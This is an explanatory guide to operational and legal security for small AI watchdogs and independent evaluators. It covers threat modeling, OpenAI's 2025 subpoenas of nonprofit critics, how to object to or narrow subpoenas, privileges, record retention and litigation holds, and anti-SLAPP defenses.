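# Operational Security for Small AI Watchdogs and Independent Evaluators

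## Which small groups scrutinize AI companies, and what can be used against them?

A small number of organizations outside the AI industry investigate, test and criticize the companies that build the most capable AI models. Many are nonprofits, and some began with a single employee. They matter largely because the companies hold most of the evidence about their own systems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes systemic opacity in the industry. To remedy this, it argues for legal protection for whistleblowers and a safe harbor for outside testers, meaning a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from legal action and loss of access.

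Where those protections are missing or weak, the groups have to rely on their own operational security, the habits and rules that keep adversaries from learning or damaging what a group needs to protect. The US military coined the term during the Vietnam War, after a team code-named Purple Dragon tried to work out why the enemy seemed to know of air raids in advance. Much of the warning came from routine, unclassified communications. Similarly, in a three-person office, a calendar entry, a train ticket and a document's edit history may each look harmless but together point to one person.

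### The groups and their means

Watchdogs investigate or criticize AI companies from outside, usually without their cooperation. The Midas Project, a US nonprofit watchdog founded by Tyler Johnston, argued that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control over its models, but had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

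Independent evaluators test AI models or company practices, often with access the company grants. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, on terms that let Anthropic redact non-public information.

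Other groups support whistleblowers and may never publish a finding about a company. They help sources, people with non-public information, to understand the law, find a lawyer or decide whether to speak at all. The AI Whistleblower Initiative does this for people inside AI companies, and its Third Opinion service lets insiders put questions to outside experts anonymously. These groups need little equipment, but any record of who asked them for help would be very useful to an employer trying to find out who leaked information.

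The sums involved are small. In late 2024 Johnston wrote on the funding site Manifund that he was The Midas Project's only full-time employee. The group had run since that summer on less than $25,000 and volunteer help. It had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants, which he expected to last a year, and he was trying to raise $119,000. Its largest institutional grant so far was $31,000. The group has since tried to grow. Its autumn 2025 job advertisement, *Program Manager*, offered $80,000 to $130,000 a year.

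METR is far larger. It lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leadership and policy teams. In 2024 it took in $13.6 million, 99.7% of it from donations, and spent $8.2 million, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. It ended the year with net assets of $5.4 million, enough for almost eight months of spending at the 2024 rate, so even the best-funded kind of evaluator could not last long without its donors.

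OpenAI employees sold shares in October 2025 at a price that valued the company at about $500 billion. Its political spending is a closer comparison with METR's budget. In Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (April 2026), Johnston put the political operation he ties to OpenAI at $125 million, about fifteen times what METR spent in all of 2024. The link to OpenAI is Johnston's claim, and he is a party to the dispute, but no plausible correction to the figure would bring it down to METR's spending.

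### What there is to protect, and from whom

Security trainers ask questions before they turn to software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights nonprofit, lists five in its guide *Surveillance Self-Defense*: what you want to protect, from whom, how bad the consequences would be if you failed, how likely it is that you will need to protect it, and how much trouble you will go to. A group's written answers form its threat model.

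EFF distinguishes what an adversary can do from what it is likely to do. A phone carrier can see whom its customers call, for example, but it is unlikely to post the list online to embarrass one of them. A threat model that ignores this distinction lists everything a powerful company could conceivably do, which is more than a three-person group can defend against.

A group that scrutinizes AI companies is usually most vulnerable through its sources. An employee exposed as a source can lose a career, and the exposure can't be undone. Unpublished findings come next, because a company that obtains a draft can prepare its rebuttal early or press the group to drop a passage. An evaluator's files may also hold the company's secrets. Anthropic said its redactions to the METR assessment removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, which implies that METR's staff had seen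 material a rival laboratory or a foreign intelligence service would want.

Access is also an asset, though a watchdog may have little control over it. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it makes heavy use of free tokens, the units in which companies meter use of their models. Funding is another asset. Johnston reported that some institutional funders found The Midas Project hard to support because adversarial work carried too much reputational and legal risk for them. Pressure on such a group may therefore work without a court case, by making donors nervous. Staff members' time, health and privacy at home also need protecting, as does the group's reputation, which one forged document published in good faith could ruin.

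These groups tend to face four kinds of adversary. Companies have lawyers, communications staff, and logs of their own systems that can help them work out who leaked. Governments can compel groups to hand over documents, and they decide on visas and tax exemptions. State hackers may want what a lab has shown a group even if they don't care about the group's opinions. Anonymous harassers need no budget and often only a home address, which they can get through doxxing, the publication of someone's address or other private details so that others can harass them.

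### Lawful pressure and unlawful attack

Much of what can hurt a small group is lawful. A company may sue, lobby, publish a rebuttal, refuse to answer questions or close a tester's account. It may also send a third-party subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony from someone who is not a party to the lawsuit. Breaking into accounts, stealing credentials and threatening violence are crimes. Retaliating against a whistleblower is often unlawful too, depending on the state and what the person reported.

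Criminals have targeted METR. METR (2026) disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used for paid access to public models in March and run up charges on it. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information, and it called both incidents near-misses.

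A group needs to know what kind of threat it faces, because the right responses can be opposites. After a theft, staff lock the account, change every password and save the logs for the police. After a subpoena, they call a lawyer. If they panic and wipe their laptops, they may break the law even if nobody involved had done so before.

A company may also have legitimate reasons for conduct that feels like an attack. It has trade secrets to guard, and it is entitled to look for evidence in a lawsuit. It closes accounts that try to extract dangerous answers because it often cannot tell a tester from a criminal. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI received subpoenas that year, which the nonprofits called intimidation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company was in litigation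 with Elon Musk and wanted to know whether competitors were behind its critics, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Both accounts can be partly true. A subpoena takes the same hours to answer whatever its sender intended, so the motive matters less for planning than one might expect.

Johnston's investigation in Model Republic began when Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, received an email from a "Michael Chen" asking for comment on a news story about an AI bill in Tennessee. The sender gave the article's full, loaded title, offered only a written exchange and used a generic address. Searches found nobody by that name at the publication. Johnston concluded that the reporter was a bot and that the site, which ran articles attacking critics of the AI industry, was itself AI-generated. He also found links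 between the site and Targeted Victory, a political consulting firm. It is unclear whether any of this broke a law, but a hurried reply to such an email could give a hostile publisher a quotation or reveal what a group was working on.

### More than computers

Human-rights defenders faced these problems long before AI companies existed, and their trainers learned that digital advice alone fails. *Holistic Security*, a 2016 manual from the Berlin nonprofit Tactical Tech, treats digital security, physical security and psychological well-being as one subject, partly because exhausted or frightened people overlook real threats and spend their energy on unfounded fears. The manual asks teams to discuss stress as part of security planning, and to map allies and neutral parties as well as adversaries.

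The *Workbook on Security* (2011) from Front Line Defenders, an Irish organization that supports activists at risk, defines risk as threats times vulnerabilities, divided by capacities. Nobody can measure those terms, but the formula is useful for deciding where to direct attention. A watchdog can seldom change whether a company is angry with it, but it can reduce its vulnerabilities, such as an old shared password, and add capacities, such as a lawyer who already knows the case.

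For critics of wealthy companies, legal safety belongs beside the other three, because one event can affect all four. Johnston received his subpoena at his front door, and in an interview that Futurism reported, he called it "a bit scary" to learn that the company had his address. The subpoena was a legal demand about digital records, but it came to his home, and the fear it caused was part of its effect.

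### A worked threat model

A fictional watchdog has three staff: a director, an investigator and an office manager. In four weeks it will publish a report arguing that an AI lab released a model before finishing the safety tests it had promised. The evidence comes from public documents, the group's own tests through a paid account, and two current employees of the lab. The group can spare $5,000 and about sixty working hours.

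The three list six threats and score each from 1 to 5 on likelihood over the next six months and on harm. On the harm scale, 1 is a nuisance and 5 ends the organization or someone's livelihood. Every score, price and number of hours here is invented to show the method.

| Threat | Likelihood | Harm | Score | Score after spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A phishing message (a trick to obtain a password) opens a staff mailbox | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
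| The lab identifies a source | 3 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| The lab sues for defamation | 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Harassers publish a staff member's home address | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| A subpoena demands the group's records | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| The lab closes the testing account | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

The group spends money and time on the top three risks. Six hardware security keys, small devices that a person must plug in or tap to log in, cost $300 and take an afternoon to set up. They lower the likelihood of successful phishing from 4 to 1 because a key will not complete a login on a fake site. Protecting the two sources costs almost no money but takes 25 hours. The investigator cuts details that only a few employees could know, paraphrases internal documents instead of reproducing them, and moves the interview notes to one encrypted laptop that nobody else uses. This lowers the likelihood that the sources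 are identified from 3 to 2, but not to 1, because the lab still has its own logs. Ten hours of a media lawyer's time before publication, at $450 an hour, cost $4,500 and lower the likelihood of a lawsuit from 2 to 1. The total is $4,800.

The ranking is less solid than the table suggests. The scales only put threats in order, so a score of 16 does not mean twice the danger of 8. If the director rates the likelihood of doxxing at 4, higher than the others do, its score rises to 12 and passes the lawsuit's. The group still keeps the lawyer, because it has agreed to give attention to any threat with a harm of 5, however unlikely it seems, since a small organization cannot spread the losses from a disaster over many years. A legal review is also most useful before publication, while staff can still take some steps against doxxing later, though they will cost more.

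The scores also depend on each other. The mailbox holds messages from the two employees, so the keys protect the sources as well. Exposure would mainly harm people who have no vote on the budget, which is a reason not to accept more risk of it to spare the group inconvenience.

The group addresses the other three threats with free measures. The investigator downloads all test results before publication day, so that if the account is closed, the group may lose future work but keeps its evidence. Each person searches for their own address online and asks the worst sites to remove it. The director writes down which lawyer to call if a subpoena comes. Then they date the page and agree on what would make them redo it. For example, if the lab's lawyers write to them before publication, the likelihood of a subpoena might rise from 2 to 4. That would raise its score to 16, the same as phishing, the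 top threat on the original list, and the group would have only $200 left to address it.

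## What should a small group do when a company subpoenas its records?

A group can often resist much of a subpoena as long as it answers on time and deletes nothing. Several small critics of OpenAI learned this in 2025, when the company subpoenaed their records for its lawsuit with Elon Musk.

### What OpenAI wanted

Musk co-founded OpenAI and later sued to stop it from changing from a business controlled by a nonprofit into a more conventional for-profit company. OpenAI countersued. In February 2025 Musk had offered $97.4 billion for the company, which OpenAI called a "sham bid" meant to obstruct its fundraising. A judge let the counterclaims go ahead that August (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI also told the court that Musk had approached Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, about financing the bid. Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed anything, but the approach gave OpenAI's lawyers a reason to ask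 who else might be helping Musk.

OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticized its restructuring. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, identifies seven: The Midas Project, Encode, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, Ekō, the Future of Life Institute and the San Francisco Foundation. Encode had three full-time employees and had worked on SB 53, a California bill on AI company transparency that was still before the legislature.

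Encode and The Midas Project each received two subpoenas, one for the organization and one for a named person. Encode's came in early August, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). A sheriff's deputy brought Nathan Calvin's papers to his home at dinner time. On August 19, a process server, someone hired to deliver legal papers, knocked at Tyler Johnston's door in Oklahoma. Johnston was in California and heard about the visit from his roommate. He received the two 15-page documents by email.

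Jason Kwon of OpenAI later posted the list of documents the company had requested from Encode, to show that the subpoena was really about Musk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz transcribed the list in *OpenAI #15*. Six of the nine requests do concern Musk, specifically whether he helped found Encode, coordinated or corresponded with it, gave it money, had a part in an open letter to OpenAI, or discussed his bid with it. Some of these also cover Meta and the Future of Life Institute.

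The other three requests are much broader. OpenAI asked for the name of every funder, with the amount and date of each gift. It asked for all documents and communications about its own governance or structure. It also asked for everything concerning SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI, which Calvin said would include private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees.

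Johnston's subpoena included the funding and governance requests, along with requests for documents about investment in OpenAI, but did not mention the bill. He said answering would in practice have meant listing every journalist, congressional office, partner organization and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. According to Field, OpenAI also asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about two other California bills, one of which might have blocked the restructuring.

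The governance request was the dangerous one for The Midas Project because the group's report, *The OpenAI Files*, drew on confidential conversations with former employees. Full compliance would have given OpenAI the names of people who had talked about the company.

Encode's lawyers sent a written objection, and the group handed over no documents. Calvin told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, that OpenAI had not replied. Johnston found a lawyer, compared notes with other recipients and learned that he did not have to produce everything. By October 2025 he had not handed over the full set of documents, though Field does not say whether he handed over any. The San Francisco Foundation received a subpoena even though it had told OpenAI at a meeting months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

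### The company's reasons

Kwon suspected that competitors were behind the critics. In Encode's case, he based this on an amicus brief, which someone outside a case submits to advise the court. Encode's brief supported some of Musk's arguments, and Kwon thought it odd for a safety group to side with Musk. He also said that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. He wrote that a third party that inserts itself into a lawsuit should expect a subpoena. He added that "all documents" was standard language, which lawyers on each side then negotiate down, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53.

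He also defended the visit to Calvin's home. He said that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its usual vendor, that deputies often work part-time as process servers, and that the vendor had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. Calvin describes the visit as a surprise.

In The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, stated the aim more bluntly. She said the groups kept dodging the question of who funded them and that their backers might hold stakes in OpenAI's competitors. The company's evidence for a link to Musk was sometimes thin. It suspected the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity partly because its chair lived in a house owned by Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, had named the company after the street's old name.

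Michael Page, a former litigator and former OpenAI employee who had worked with several of the groups, answered Kwon in a thread that Mowshowitz reproduces. Page accepted that the counterclaims gave OpenAI a right to evidence of harassment by Musk, but only through narrow requests that had some basis. He said that Encode's brief already disclosed funding information, and that The Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had filed no brief. The recipients had all campaigned against the restructuring. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that requests this broad might suit a fight between two giant companies but were oppressive when aimed at nonprofits. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great."

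OpenAI's explanation holds up for the six requests about Musk but is much weaker for the other three, because a group can have views on SB 53 without any connection to him. But the breadth of those three does not prove that OpenAI's leaders meant to intimidate anyone. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested that the company might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them, which he did not think was much better.

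The court also had doubts about the extent of OpenAI's requests. A magistrate judge, who handles disputes over evidence before trial, had allowed some discovery about Musk's bid. *Musk's lawyers try to stop OpenAI obtaining bid documents from Meta* (The Star, 2025) reports that Musk's lawyers then objected to what they called OpenAI's "expansive discovery" from Meta. The judge began to reconsider after seeing how much the company was trying to "drive through this opening." On August 29, the judge blocked further discovery into the bid and Meta's role in it, saying the subject must wait (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*).

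This ruling dealt with the bid, though critics often cite it as a rebuke of the nonprofit subpoenas. It helped the nonprofits indirectly by weakening one of OpenAI's reasons for requesting their records. OpenAI still kept trying, and the Future of Life Institute received its subpoena on October 2.

Musk lost in May 2026, when the trial judge adopted an advisory jury's finding that he had sued too late and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The dismissal did not resolve the nonprofits' dispute over the subpoenas. Kwon had said in October 2025 that discovery was closed and that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. Neither he nor Calvin described any ruling on whether Encode had to answer them.

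The effects of the subpoenas have outlasted the requests for records. Insurers refused to cover Johnston's group, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the subpoenas among the reasons nonprofit leaders are uneasy about the OpenAI Foundation, the roughly $130 billion organization that came out of the restructuring.

### The first fourteen days

In federal civil cases such as Musk's, Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs subpoenas to people and groups who aren't parties to the case. State courts have their own rules and deadlines, and demands from prosecutors or state attorneys general follow other procedures. Rule 45 does not apply to a foreigner living abroad, so a party that wants documents from a critic in London generally has to go through an international treaty and the British courts.

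On the day the subpoena arrives, the group should write down when and how it came, stop all routine deletion and call a lawyer. Avoiding delivery seldom works. *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that process servers and investigators tried 11 times to serve Musk's subpoena on a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, after which the magistrate judge let Musk send it by FedEx. A group that receives two subpoenas, one addressed to the group and one to a person, as Encode and The Midas Project did, must answer both. The personal subpoena can reach that person's texts and private email, which is a good reason to keep work out of personal accounts.

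A subpoena recipient who objects to producing documents must say so in writing within 14 days of service, or by the compliance date if that is sooner. If the knock at Johnston's door counted as service, his deadline to object was September 2. A group that misses the deadline may lose its right to object, though judges sometimes excuse a late objection if the group is not a party to the lawsuit and acted in good faith, or if the request is plainly excessive.

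If the group objects by letter in time, it need not produce the documents it objected to unless a court orders it to, and the sender must go to court to seek that order. Encode objected to OpenAI's subpoena, and OpenAI did not pursue it. Other senders may be more persistent, especially if they badly need a document for trial. A judge may later read the letter, so it should give specific grounds for objecting to each request. Typical grounds are that the request has nothing to do with the lawsuit, that the sender already has the documents or could get them from its opponent, that the search would cost too much, or that a privilege applies.

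An objection letter does not excuse anyone from testifying. Someone subpoenaed for a deposition (questioning under oath before trial) has to attend, reach an agreement with the sender or ask a court to step in.

Most disputes then go to negotiation. The lawyers can agree on a shorter period, fewer people's mailboxes, a list of search terms or fewer requests. A small group can also offer a signed statement in place of a search. Johnston said he would happily have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him, and a one-page declaration saying so would have answered the question Kwon said he was asking. A group should check its records before signing, including for gifts that came through intermediaries, because a false statement under oath could harm it more than the subpoena would.

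If the talks fail, the group can file a motion to quash, which asks a court to cancel or narrow the subpoena. The group files in the federal district where it would have to comply, usually near home. Johnston would probably have filed in Oklahoma rather than in the California court hearing Musk's case. The judge must quash or modify a subpoena that demands privileged material, allows too little time or imposes an undue burden.

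The *Benjamin Mann motion to quash deposition subpoena* (2025), from another lawsuit involving OpenAI, is a useful model. Mann, a former OpenAI employee, was not a party to the case. His lawyers argued that he knew nothing unique about the company, that the plaintiffs had not first tried to get the information from OpenAI, and that a deposition would unduly burden him given his personal responsibilities. As a fallback, they asked the judge to make the plaintiffs finish questioning OpenAI first, then to limit the length and scope of his deposition. A judge who is reluctant to cancel a subpoena may well accept a compromise like this.

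Grimmelmann pointed out that a motion to quash can cost as much as complying. For a group with few documents and no confidential sources, complying with a narrowed request may be cheaper and attract less attention.

Before handing over any documents, a group should seek a protective order, a court order that limits who may see the documents and what they may do with them. The strictest common version lets only the other side's outside lawyers read them. This formally keeps a source's name from the company's managers and security staff, but lawyers paid by the company still see it, so withholding the name protects the source much better.

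A group lists the documents it withholds as privileged in a privilege log, with enough detail about each for the other side to challenge the claim. An ordinary log gives the date, author and recipients of every message. Those details can expose a watchdog's source, because a log that shows six emails with a particular engineer in the week before a leak could be enough for the company to identify who leaked. The group's lawyer should ask early for a log by category, such as "communications with confidential sources, March to June," and go to the judge if the other side refuses.

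The rule also offers some help with the cost of responding. A party that sends a subpoena must take reasonable steps to avoid burdening the recipient, and a judge can make it pay if it does not, though judges seldom do. A more useful protection applies when a court orders an outsider to produce documents over its objection. The court must then protect the outsider from significant expense. In 2013 a federal appeals court applied this to Legal Voice, a women's rights nonprofit that had spent about $20,000 answering a subpoena from the opposing side in a dispute over emergency contraception. The court held that $20,000 was significant and that the trial judge could not leave the nonprofit to pay all of it. The protection depends on a court order, so a group that complies without objecting may have to pay the full cost itself.

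### Which records can a group keep private?

Associational privilege, which comes from the First Amendment, protects a group's members, donors and internal communications from forced disclosure. A court can override it if the other side's need is strong enough. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the state had demanded the NAACP's membership lists. The NAACP turned over other records but withheld the names of its ordinary members, and a state court fined it $100,000 for contempt. The NAACP showed that members whose names had come out before had lost jobs and faced threats, and the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the group could keep the names secret.

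*Perry v. Schwarzenegger*, a 2010 appeals court decision, shows how the privilege works in a civil lawsuit. Couples challenging California's ban on same-sex marriage asked for the internal messages of the campaign that had put it on the ballot. Under the court's two-stage test, the group must first show, for instance through sworn statements from those involved, that disclosure would probably discourage people from joining or speaking freely. The other side must then show that the information is highly relevant to its case and unavailable elsewhere, and that its request is no wider than necessary. The campaign won, but the court limited its ruling to private messages among the core people shaping strategy.

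Under this test, Encode could have resisted some of OpenAI's requests more easily than others. It would have had a strong claim to withhold its full donor list, since donors with no link to Musk had no bearing on the case, and a good claim to withhold its internal strategy messages on SB 53. Its emails to legislators and journalists were not internal, so it would have had to argue mainly that they were irrelevant and burdensome to produce. If Musk had donated to Encode, the group would have had little chance of withholding the donation, because the counterclaims made it relevant.

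In 2026 the Supreme Court let First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a Christian nonprofit that runs pregnancy centers and opposes abortion, go ahead with a federal challenge to a New Jersey subpoena for its donors' names. The state's attorney general had issued the subpoena while investigating whether the group misled donors and clients. Lower federal courts had called the challenge premature because no state court had yet enforced the subpoena, but the Supreme Court held that a demand for donors' names can do harm before anyone enforces it. It did not decide whether New Jersey could eventually get the names. The ruling matters to an AI watchdog mainly if a state official, rather than a company, wants its records.

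A watchdog that publishes its findings may also claim a reporter's privilege, a qualified right to withhold sources and unpublished material. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court refused to let reporters use the First Amendment to avoid testifying before a grand jury, but most federal appeals courts have since recognized some protection in civil cases. People who don't work for newspapers can claim the privilege too. In 1977 an appeals court let a documentary filmmaker claim it when Kerr-McGee wanted his material on Karen Silkwood, a worker at the company's Oklahoma plutonium plant who died while gathering evidence of safety failures. Several courts ask whether the person meant to inform the public from the start of the research.

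The interviews for *The OpenAI Files* would fit that description well. Texts with a legislator about a bill's wording would not, even if the same person later wrote an article about the bill. A group that both investigates and lobbies should keep its investigation files separate from its lobbying files, and should record at the start of each investigation that it intends to publish the results. Many states also have shield laws for journalists, some stronger than the federal privilege, but they do not bind a federal court deciding federal claims.

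### Demands to an email or cloud provider

A company may subpoena the group's email host instead of the group. Under the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, a provider may not give the contents of a customer's messages to a private litigant in response to a civil subpoena. Apple tried to use such a subpoena to learn who had leaked a product plan to two news websites. In 2006, a California appeals court refused to let it obtain the messages from one site's email provider, and held that the state's shield law also covered the sites' publishers.

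The protection covers only contents. A provider may still disclose metadata such as account names, login times and internet addresses, which is often enough to identify a source. A company can also subpoena the group itself for the same emails, since Rule 45 covers anything within the recipient's control, but the group then knows about the request and can object.

Prosecutors have more power than companies because they can use a grand jury subpoena, without a judge's prior approval, to get a customer's name, address, payment details and connection records from a provider. Providers now generally insist on a search warrant before handing over the contents of email. Many providers tell the customer before they comply, unless a court order forbids it. A group should check a provider's policy on this before choosing it, because notice may be the group's only chance to ask a judge to intervene.

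Four anonymous critics of the Trump administration got that chance in 2026. Naham (2026), in *Pirro's use of 'bad-faith' subpoenas to investigate Trump admin 'critics' must stop*, describes the lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union filed for them on November 27. They had learned that the office of Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney in Washington, was using grand jury subpoenas to Bluesky, X and Instagram to identify them. Their complaint alleges that the inquiry, "Investigation 18," is a bad-faith effort to retaliate against critics. It asks the court to protect everyone whose identity prosecutors have demanded or will demand in this way. So far these are only allegations, but *Branzburg* leaves room for the plaintiffs' argument, because the Supreme Court said there that a grand jury investigation conducted in bad faith would raise different questions.

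None of the four is an AI watchdog, but the method would work just as well on an anonymous account that posts leaked documents from a lab. A small group can prepare by giving its providers as little information as possible, which includes keeping home addresses out of billing records and closing accounts it no longer uses.

A court can override a provider's promise to delete data. In 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve user data it would otherwise have deleted, and OpenAI complained that this would take months of engineering work, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Case Amplifies Legal Tension Between Discovery, Privacy*. An investigator who had pasted interview notes into ChatGPT and then deleted the chat could not have assumed the notes were gone.

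### Deleting records, before and after

A group cannot hand over an email that it lawfully deleted a year before a subpoena arrived. A retention schedule, which sets how long each kind of record is kept before routine deletion, is therefore one of the few protections that work against every kind of legal demand. In *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court said that businesses commonly have such policies, partly to keep information from others, including the government, and that following a valid one is not normally wrongful.

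The facts of that case are still a warning. Andersen audited Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. As a federal investigation approached, Andersen's managers urged staff to follow the firm's neglected deletion policy, and staff then shredded tons of documents. The Court overturned the firm's conviction because the jury instructions were faulty, but by then Andersen had almost ceased to exist.

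Deleting records on a regular schedule can look like a cover-up if it continues after a group reasonably expects a lawsuit or subpoena. At that point, the group should impose a litigation hold, which means it stops deleting anything that might be relevant. Many courts hold that someone outside a lawsuit has a duty to preserve evidence only once the subpoena arrives, but a watchdog would be unwise to rely on that, because the company might also sue it. A threatening letter from the company's lawyers is a clear reason to start a hold. If an ally in the same campaign is subpoenaed, the need for a hold is less clear, and the group should ask a lawyer.

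Deleting records after notice of a subpoena can lead to contempt of court. Deleting them corruptly, to keep evidence out of a federal proceeding, is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Leaving automatic deletion on can also have legal consequences. While Epic Games was suing Google, Google let many employees' chats keep disappearing after 24 hours, and in 2023 the judge told the jury it could assume the lost messages would have hurt Google's case.

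For a three-person office, the litigation hold can be a single dated page. It should list the subjects, accounts, phones and laptops it covers, and name the person who turns off automatic deletion on each account and device. The hold also covers disappearing messages with sources if they are relevant. Volunteers and contractors need a copy. The hold stays in force after the group objects to the subpoena, since a court may still order it to produce the records, and ends only when a lawyer confirms that the case is over.

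A deletion schedule needs exceptions for tax and grant records, which a group must keep for as long as the law and its funders require. The group should also keep the evidence behind everything it has published for as long as someone could sue over it, which for defamation is one to three years in most states. Deleting interview notes the day after publication protects sources from a subpoena, but it also destroys evidence the group would need to defend itself if sued.

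### What a search costs

As an illustration, suppose a group has three mailboxes that each gain 10,000 messages a year, and it has kept everything for four years. A company demands all communications about itself. Search terms pick out a tenth of the messages, and a reviewer who charges $300 an hour reads 50 of them an hour. One in twenty of the messages reviewed is privileged, and the reviewer can log ten privileged messages an hour. A lawyer who charges $450 an hour spends 20 hours on objections and negotiation.

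| | Keeps everything | Deletes after one year | Keeps everything, but narrows the request to Musk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages on file | 120,000 | 30,000 | 120,000 |
| Messages to review | 12,000 | 3,000 | 200 |
| Review time and cost | 240 hours, $72,000 | 60 hours, $18,000 | 4 hours, $1,200 |
| Privilege log | 60 hours, $18,000 | 15 hours, $4,500 | 1 hour, $300 |
| Lawyer | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
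| Total | $99,000 | $31,500 | $10,500 |

The one-year schedule saves $67,500, more than The Midas Project had in the bank and in pending grants in late 2024. Narrowing the request saves $88,500 and requires no preparation, but unlike the schedule, it depends on the company's agreement or a judge's order. A volunteer lawyer would take $9,000 off each total. Encode had free counsel, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

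The schedule also saves less in practice, because a group that investigates one company will need to keep much of what that company asks for. If 5,000 of the older messages belong to the evidence files for published reports, the group must review those too, which raises its bill to $69,000 and cuts the saving to $30,000.

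## What can a lawsuit cost a critic, and which laws limit it?

A company that sues a critic can demand damages as well as documents, and the critic can't just send a letter of objection and wait. In the United States, each side normally pays its own lawyers whoever wins, so a group can defeat a weak claim and still run out of money. Media Matters for America, a liberal nonprofit that monitors right-wing media, spent more than $15 million on lawyers in 20 months, according to a New York Times investigation summarized by The Advocate. At $750,000 a month, the $50,000 that The Midas Project had in late 2024 would have lasted two days.

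A strategic lawsuit against public participation, or SLAPP, is a suit brought mainly to burden a critic with costs. Plaintiffs almost always reject the label and say they want compensation for real harm, which they have sometimes suffered.

### The claims

The obvious claim is defamation, which requires the company to show that the critic published a false statement of fact that damaged its reputation. If the company is a public figure, as a large AI company usually would be in a dispute about safety, it must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the critic knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true. In the summer of 2026 the Supreme Court declined the lawyer Alan Dershowitz's request to revisit that rule in a case against CNN, according to Techdirt's *actual malice* archive. Business disparagement, a related claim about a company's products or trade, generally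 requires proof of a specific financial loss.

Because falsehood and malice are hard to prove, companies often look for claims that don't require proving them. Someone who tests a product through an ordinary account has usually accepted its terms of service, and the company can sue for breach of contract even if everything the tester published is true. It can also claim interference with business, meaning that the critic wrongfully drove away customers or partners.

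A watchdog with leaked documents has more reason to worry about trade secret law, since accuracy is no defense there either. Federal law protects an employee who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official to report a suspected violation of the law, but that protection doesn't cover giving the same document to a watchdog. The watchdog has a fair First Amendment argument for publishing material of public concern that it received lawfully, but the argument is much weaker if it asked the employee to take the document.

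### An early dismissal

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British-American nonprofit, reported that hate speech rose on X, formerly Twitter, after Elon Musk bought it. X sued in July 2023, alleging that CCDH's researchers had abused their access to its data and that their reports had helped cost it at least tens of millions of dollars in advertising, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge dismisses Elon Musk’s lawsuit against anti-hate watchdog on free-speech grounds* (2024). The claims included breach of contract and computer fraud, but not defamation.

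In March 2024, Judge Breyer dismissed the entire case in *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* (Breyer, 2024). X complained of scraping, the automated collection of data, but could not show any damage directly from it. X sought money only for advertisers' reactions to what the center said, according to JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses lawsuit by X against nonprofit anti-hate speech organization* (2024). The judge wrote that X wanted to be "spared the burdens of pleading a defamation claim" while seeking compensation for harm to its reputation (quoted in Techdirt). According to EFF, the computer-fraud claim failed because X had not shown a significant loss. The judge also refused to let X amend its complaint, and X appealed in April 2024.

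The Center for Countering Digital Hate responded to X's lawsuit with an anti-SLAPP motion, which most US states allow in some form. Its *Motion to Dismiss, Anti-SLAPP Motion to Strike* (2023), filed less than four months after X sued, also included an ordinary request for dismissal. Under California's statute, the defendant must first show that the claims arise from speech or petitioning on a public issue. The plaintiff must then show a probability of winning, which means a legally sound claim with at least some evidence behind it. If the plaintiff can't, the judge strikes the claim.

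Filing the motion also normally freezes discovery, the most expensive stage of most lawsuits. A defendant who wins the motion can recover its legal fees from the plaintiff, so a lawyer may take a strong case without charging a small group up front. The statute applies based on the substance of a claim, so a company can't escape it by relabeling a complaint about speech as a contract dispute. Large companies can use the motion too, including against small plaintiffs.

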